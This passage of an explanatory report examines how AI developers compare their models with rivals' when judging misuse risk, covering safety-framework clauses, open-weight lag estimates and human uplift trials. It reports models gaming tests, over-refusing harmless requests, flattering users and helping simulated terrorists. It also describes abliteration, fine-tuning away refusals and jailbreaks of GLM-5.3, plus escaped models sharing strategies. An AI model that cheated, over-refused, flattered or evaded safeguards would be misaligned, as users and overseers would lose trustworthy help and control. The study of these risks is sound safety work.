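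All three push Anthropic towards more caution. But the commitment to match careful competitors applies only if *all* of them are careful. If one close rival has weak safeguards, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

Anthropic also has rules for using marginal risk as an argument. If it decides that the industry's absolute risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of proceeding, and its efforts to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the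 chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

For one threshold, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It gives the example of a baseline fixed at 2023, where the team has only that year's best AI models. Unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this one includes help from early chatbots.

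### Four shorter clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred openly or implicitly to competitors' models. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, these were Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording below is as it stood that month:

| Company | Wording | What the company may compare with |
|---|---|---|
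| Google DeepMind | Security levels may change if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security | Rivals' public models |
| Meta | A model is Critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | Apparently everything else available, including rival models |
| Microsoft | Considers "marginal capability uplift" over current tools, "including currently available open-weights models" | Open-weight models and other tools |
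| Amazon | Looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Unclear; "existing tools" may include other models |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the argument that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

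Meta's test is the hardest for a model to fail. If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, the attack would still be possible without one of them, because the other could enable it. Read literally, the test would rate neither model Critical for enabling that attack. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

Amazon's example of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline, but "existing tools" could also include the best chatbots already available. An outsider could not tell from this phrase whether a model would cross Amazon's threshold if it helped much more than a search engine but only slightly more than those chatbots.

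### What a company must establish before lowering safeguards

Williams and colleagues argue that a company has to establish three things before it can lower its safeguards because of a rival: that the rival's model has crossed the relevant threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. If a company was 80% sure of each, and its judgements were independent, it would be only 51% sure that all three were true.

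A company may find a rival's model hard to assess because it may have to rely on public claims, which can be incomplete or exaggerated and often come from different tests. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed basing shared safety limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which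 come from its internal code.

The rival's safeguards are probably harder to judge than its model's ability. A tester can see a refusal, but not the monitoring behind the service or what the company removed from the training data. Companies may keep such measures secret for commercial or security reasons, and different techniques can give equivalent protection. OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If so, it would often lack the facts that its own clause requires it to confirm.

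A company that overestimates its rival's ability, or underestimates its rival's safeguards, will be too ready to lower its own safeguards. Commercial pressure encourages both mistakes. The opposite mistakes would cost the company money but would not lead it to remove a safeguard people needed.

OpenAI's clause does not define a "meaningful" increase in total risk. The company's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If one such event caused $200 billion in damage, raising its yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point would add $200 million a year in expected damage. A company could therefore be wrong to ignore an increase that looks negligible as a percentage.

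### When would misuse risk stay the same?

Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which a developer could lower its safeguards against misuse to the level of an equally capable rival model without changing total risk. Attackers must know about the rival's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, though these are judgements rather than measurements of how attackers behave.

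Suppose again that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, with a 3% chance of success if they use a weakly guarded model and 2% if they don't. A rival has already released such a model. If every attacker uses it, 30 attacks succeed, and a second company can lower its safeguards without adding to that number.

Suppose only the people behind 400 of the attempts know about the rival's model. They succeed 12 times, and everybody else also succeeds 12 times, for a total of 24. If the second company is better known and lowers its safeguards, all the attackers may end up with a weakly guarded model, which would raise the total to 30. Skilled attackers are more likely to have heard of the rival's model already, so the condition probably holds better for them than for amateurs.

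OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment. If it named the other developer, attackers could learn where to find a dangerous model with weak safeguards, but without the name, outsiders would have little chance to check OpenAI's reasoning.

The difficulty of switching models can produce the same increase from 24 to 30 even if everyone knows about the rival's model. Williams and colleagues think switching is usually easy, but someone used to a chatbot on a company's website may struggle to run an open-weight model, which can require powerful hardware and some technical skill. That person might use the second company's model for an attack if its safeguards were removed, but never get the rival's model working.

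Attackers may also gain from using two models with different strengths. If using both models with weak safeguards gives them a 4% chance of success, lowering the second company's safeguards raises the number of successful attacks from 30 to 40, even though every attacker already had the rival's model. Two models can have the same overall score but different strengths, so a company would need to test them together before relying on this condition.

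### Accidents and loss of control

An attacker who already has one suitable model may not need another. Accidents are different, because each company's users face the risk from the product they use. Williams and colleagues give examples of models that worsen a user's mental health, assist with suicide or give bad medical advice.

Suppose two companies' models each perform 100 million tasks a year. One company has weak safeguards and three failures per million tasks, while the other has strong safeguards and one per million. Together they have 400 failures a year. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to its rival's standard, it adds 200 failures and the rival's 300 still occur, so the total rises to 600.

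Total harm could stay the same if a company took tasks away from a rival with equally weak safeguards. But a company that relaxes safeguards on an existing product puts its current users at greater risk. For those users, the new version should be compared with the safer one they had before.

Each model also adds to the risk of loss of control, so a company can't justify a 1% chance of losing control of its model by pointing out that a competitor already runs the same risk. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, the chance of at least one event is 1.99%, almost double that of one model alone. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which could raise the combined danger further.

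### The argument over post-AI baselines

The case for a post-AI baseline is that it measures what withholding a model would prevent. In the first example of this section, attackers had a 2.9% chance of success without the new model and 3% with it. Withholding the model would therefore prevent one successful attack in every 1,000 attempts, and 29 would still succeed. The figure of 20 from the pre-AI baseline would greatly exaggerate the effect of withholding it.

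Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it expanded in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it monitors. A company that spends this much to prevent very little harm might do more good by spending the money on something else. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

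Biosecurity offers a partial precedent. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may judge that one more adds relatively little risk, while work with a new pathogen is harder to accept. But Williams and colleagues point out that those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight and that AI companies do not.

The result of a post-AI comparison depends on when it is made. A model that adds ten attacks a year over anything now available may add none once a rival releases an equally capable model. If that happens after six months, withholding the first model prevents about five attacks. Defenders would also have those six months to repair their systems, as with Mythos Preview.

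The main objection to using marginal risk is that nobody is responsible for the total risk. In the example of five releases, every company could truthfully say that withholding its own model would make little difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that using marginal risk could lead to this kind of "risk creep".

Comparisons with rivals also let the least careful company set the standard. If one company drops its safeguards, the others can cite it and lower theirs. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the other developer, but it could keep that promise and still lower its safeguards most of the way to that developer's level. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones,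 but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art.

Williams and colleagues also compare the problem to the case of a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Accepting all of these claims about marginal risk would excuse everyone who caused the illness. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold each owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

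I think these arguments conflict less than they seem to.

### Which baseline suits which decision

A company that is deciding whether an ability is dangerous should use a pre-AI baseline with a fixed year. Otherwise it could rate a model below High merely because an equally dangerous one came out first. A fixed year also suits governments and industry bodies that need to track the total help from AI over many releases. They would have to specify the year, because the amount of help available from AI differed greatly between 2021 and 2023.

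When a company is deciding how much of its earlier safety work still applies to a new model, the right comparison is its own previous model. Under its framework, OpenAI tests incremental updates if their abilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. As with any moving baseline, many small updates can add up to a large change that no single comparison reveals.

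A post-AI baseline suits decisions about withholding, delaying or limiting a release, because the company needs to know what difference its action would make. It also suits some decisions about how strongly to protect a model's weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing this one. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparisons with open models for security measures, but leaves it unclear whether companies may use them for other safety measures.

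A company deciding whether to weaken its safeguards against misuse needs to compare its model with what people can already do using other AI models. It should also publish a comparison with what people could do before AI, so that others can see how much risk it is treating as unavoidable. A rival's weaker safeguards do not justify weakening safeguards against accidents and loss of control.

No company can determine from its own marginal figure whether society should accept the total, or absolute, risk. Anthropic's policy at least requires it to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own share is small. But to calculate its share, Anthropic would need to know what its competitors' models can do, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell which of its three competitor scenarios applies.

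## Measuring what other developers' models can already do

A developer that claims its model adds little to what attackers already have needs to measure other companies' models as well as its own. How much it can measure depends on its access to them:

| Rival's model | What a developer can test | What stands in the way | What it must take from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Ability with refusals on or off, and after further training | Cost and time; no access to training data | How the rival trained the model |
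| Sold through an interface | Answers and actions, as any customer sees them | Filters, terms of use, hidden reasoning | Ability with safeguards off; monitoring behind the service |
| Restricted access | Nothing, unless the rival lets it in | The rival chooses who gets access | Almost everything |
| Unreleased | Nothing | Secrecy | Whatever the rival discloses |

Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model privately, train it further and remove its refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the testers used "abliteration", which alters a model's weights to suppress refusals, and that GLM-5.3 could still do most of its normal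 tasks afterwards. But without access to the training data, a rival can't easily tell whether it included the test questions.

A developer that tests another company's model through its public interface has only a customer's access. It can't turn off the filters, and the seller can block its account for asking dangerous questions. Terms of use also commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. The developer usually has to rely on the seller's system card, or on a government institute with better access, for results with the safeguards off.

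When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, other developers had to rely on Anthropic's report and on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For unreleased models, they can only extrapolate from earlier releases. Access to a model can also change within days. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

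### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first asked whether attackers could train the larger model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, which it could answer only by testing its rivals' models.

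Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had judged open releases by how often the model refused unsafe requests, although attackers can train the refusals away. The OpenAI team therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

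The team first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general scores. For biology, the team then trained the model to answer questions with a web browser. The training material included laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find hidden text. The team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

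For comparison, the team tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had rated below High. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much a browser would improve R1's results.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest open model, but often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in published protocols. It led clearly only on a new set of questions about unpublished protocols. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release.

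The cybersecurity training hardly helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities in private could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would risk being detected.

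SecureBio, the nonprofit that later tested GPT-5.6 for biological risk, worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. These outside tests supported the comparison with o3. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so the tests could not show whether gpt-oss was ahead of the newest open models.

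OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase biological risk, and that finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for misbehaviour and weak safeguards. Each used the other's public API, and each relaxed some of its own external filters so that they would not interrupt the tests, which it would not have done for an ordinary customer.

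*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. A Claude-based agent played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns each. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

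Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed help to simulated users who were planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

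OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and found that both matched o3's perfect scores at keeping a secret password. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the difference from o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. On factual questions designed to provoke invented answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and invented more answers. A customer might prefer either, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

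Neither company claimed a precise comparison. Anthropic could not use tests that required the models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not support that model. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that human attackers had written to break particular models, so these tests could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. The exercise was better at finding faults that a company had missed in its own models than at ranking the two companies.

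### How far behind are open models?

Public institutes and independent researchers often express the gap between open and closed models in months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses this calculation:

> Lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first reached the same score

In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time an open model took to match GPT-5.4's score, and open models may take more or less time to reach 60.

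In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran models ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

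On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated network, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

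The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It combined the scores with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, so that they best fit this formula:

> Chance that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

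CAISI then converts ability into points, on a scale where each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times out of four.

DeepSeek's published scores put its V4 model about two months behind the leading US models, but CAISI's put it about eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had not published, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can choose which public results to report, and its model may have seen some of the questions in training. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

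Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. It publishes its estimates in *Open-weight models*, along with a separate cybersecurity estimate, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as reported by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
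| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

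The figures don't show clearly whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimates for cybersecurity fell between 2025 and July 2026, but Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A developer worried about cyberattacks should use a cybersecurity estimate, preferably one for the skill in its threat model.

### Scores from different harnesses

A developer may be tempted to save time by copying a rival's score from its system card and comparing it with its own. As Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggested, the harness can account for much of the difference. Even the number of attempts can change the result. If a model has a 12% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 72% chance of at least one success in ten:

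> 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

One company could report 12% and another 72% for the same model on the same task, and both would be right.

Scores on the same test may not be comparable if they come from different assessments. ExploitBench is a test built from 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 samples on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The strongest models' success rate in the second assessment was about four times GLM-5.3's in the first, but this doesn't establish that they were four times as good, because the two assessments may have used different prompts, computing budgets and numbers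 of attempts.

Running every model in the same harness removes some of these differences but can favour the model the harness was built for. Anthropic used a text-only harness that it had optimised for Claude, and Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. In a test of hidden sabotage, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences in the models' general ability within Anthropic's set-up, which discarded their private reasoning between turns.

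A tester can check its set-up by first reproducing one of the rival's published results. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4's score on the public science questions before relying on its other tests. If a tester can't get close to the published score, its set-up may be at fault.

Comparing models at equal computing budgets can also hide differences in price, which matter to attackers. A full run of AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help most where failed attempts carry no penalty.

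Scoring rules need to match too. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. As with METR's tests of Sol, a score that counts results from forbidden shortcuts can't be compared with one that excludes them.

### More effort on one's own model

Developers know their own models best and may spend months drawing out their abilities, then test a rival's model with its default settings. The difference in effort carries straight into the comparison:

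> Measured lead = true lead + ability missed in the rival's model − ability missed in one's own

Suppose a developer's model could solve 60% of the tasks and a rival's could solve 58%. If the developer underestimates its own model by two points and its rival's by ten, it will measure 58% and 48%, and its lead will appear to be ten points instead of two.

The gpt-oss study had this bias because Wallace and colleagues retrained only OpenAI's model; they did not have the capacity to retrain all the others. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst the other open models could do. The bias probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which strengthens their conclusion that the release added little risk.

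Underestimating other developers' models is dangerous when a company uses its lead to argue that defenders have time to prepare. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, but it did not specially tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the real gap may be shorter.

Safeguards can bias the comparison in either direction. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the US models they compared with Kimi K3. A company that tested its own model without safeguards, but a rival's through the public interface, could mistake the rival's filters for a lack of ability. If it tested the rival's model with safeguards off and its own with safeguards on, it would make its own look less dangerous by comparison.

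### How a comparison expires

A comparison can go out of date before it is published. When OpenAI and Anthropic released their joint results on 27 August 2025, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which neither company had included in the tests.

A developer's claim that only its model can do something can quickly become outdated. The months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview show this for the claim that no other model can build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help.

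| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | Anthropic calls it the first such model |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also makes one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has observed | A rival may be close, but its model is closed |
| June | Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.2, which fails all of Anthropic's hardest exploit tasks | Probably still true of open models |
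| July | Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones in one of ten runs but gains full control in none of the ExploitBench samples | Open models are catching up |
| August | Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3 | Probably false from this point |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its tests of GLM-5.3 | Anthropic itself reports that such models "have now arrived" |

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. An attacker would still have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use it. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its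 own assessment.

On this measure, the open model took about four months to catch up. On Barry's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind closed models, so it may not match Mythos Preview in other skills. But an attacker needs only the skills for a particular attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six recent releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

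Suppose a developer compares its model with all the others two months before release, finds that only its own has a certain capability, and then sells the model for six months. If an open-weight model catches up four months after release, the finding will be false for the last two months of sales. The developer could avoid this by dating the finding and repeating the comparison whenever a strong open-weight model appears.

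A comparison with a closed model can become outdated and understate the risk that a developer's own model adds. A developer might decide that its model adds little risk because a rival sells an equally capable one with weak filters. If the rival then strengthens its filters or withdraws its model, the first developer's model adds more risk than before, even though it hasn't changed. A company can't withdraw open weights in this way, because people who have downloaded them can keep using and sharing them.

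## Testing whether people achieve more with the model

A developer that has compared its model with every rival still does not know how much more people can achieve with it. A benchmark score comes from a tester who gives the model well-formed questions and checks the answers. Someone who wants to use the model has to think of the questions, notice when an answer is wrong, and then do the work. A trial measures uplift by comparing two groups of people:

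> Uplift = success rate of people with the model − success rate of similar people without it

A model with high scores may add little to what people can achieve if they could already find the same answers elsewhere, or if they can't put the answers to use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for both what Beam, an open-weight model, knows and what people could do with it. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models and about twice a reference score for expert biologists. But when ten novices each spent five hours using Beam to write a plan for a hypothetical biological threat, nine of the plans scored zero.

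### How to build a trial

The participants should resemble the people in the threat model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon ran on an unreleased model, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants. In three of the four fields, the participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's advice, and that experts could already plan an attack without it.

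The developer assigns participants to groups at random, so that the groups differ in talent and motivation only by chance. To measure the model's full ability, the developer should give one group a version that doesn't refuse requests and some training in how to use it. The comparison group usually gets internet search with AI tools blocked.

Amazon had three groups write plans for an attack. One used only a search engine, and another had the model from the start. The third used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

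Alternatively, each person can work both with and without the model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI helps people repair software flaws, has every participant repair two programs by hand and two with AI. For each program, some participants work by hand and others use AI, so an easy program can't favour either method.

The developer should choose its measure of success before the trial, or it could later pick whichever one suits it. Amazon's safety framework sets a threshold at "material uplift", a term that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised as undefined. Gupta and colleagues now count a gain as material if it is statistically significant and is at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. The graders did not know which plans came from people with access to the model.

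A person can write a good plan for an attack and still fail to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses "real uplift" only for cases where a beginner becomes able to do a complex technical task competently, rather than just learning more about it.

The time limit can bias the result in either direction. The software study allows 30 minutes per program. If AI only makes people faster, a short limit will make it look as though the comparison group could never have finished. If people need weeks to learn how to use a model well, the same limit will hide most of the benefit.

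### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on biology. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that models a skill with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

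All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI blocked. Nobody taught either group the laboratory work, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

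Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few successes give very little information about the size of any effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest on a task that 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created.

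Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step.

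These results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled a novice's chance of completing a typical task under these conditions. They do not rule out a doubling or no benefit at all.

The results also don't show what a more skilled user could do with the same models. The participants often failed to get accurate answers, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so even those who finished did not show they could do the whole job alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and specialised tools may help more.

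### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

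For a comparison of two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of people needed is:

> People per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices: an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. Suppose a developer wants to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

> 7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 318

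Such a study would need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in all, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The one-sided test they used, which looks only for an improvement, would still require about 250 per group. If all 640 people attended 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend almost 100,000 hours in the laboratory.

Few developers could do this for every release. The models would also keep changing during a trial. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new ones during the eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues added them partway through. They published in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

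A developer can get more information from the same number of people by choosing an outcome that more of them will reach, as Hong and colleagues did by counting completed steps. But someone who completes more steps may still never finish the task.

### Computer tasks and newer models

Trials on computers are cheaper, and one with models from the same period found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

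*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A model can supply most of an answer to a written question, but it can't operate lab equipment for a beginner. Cyberattacks may be closer to digital analysis, because an agent can carry out many of the steps itself.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were discarding or spoiling good answers. As people learn to use AI better, uplift could rise without any change to the model. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

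Developers have since run their own trials on newer models:

| Trial | People | Task | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet without AI | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core sequence |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
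| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written attack plans | Search engine | Material uplift in one of four fields |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Written plan, five hours | A rival model, Kimi K3 | Mean score 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

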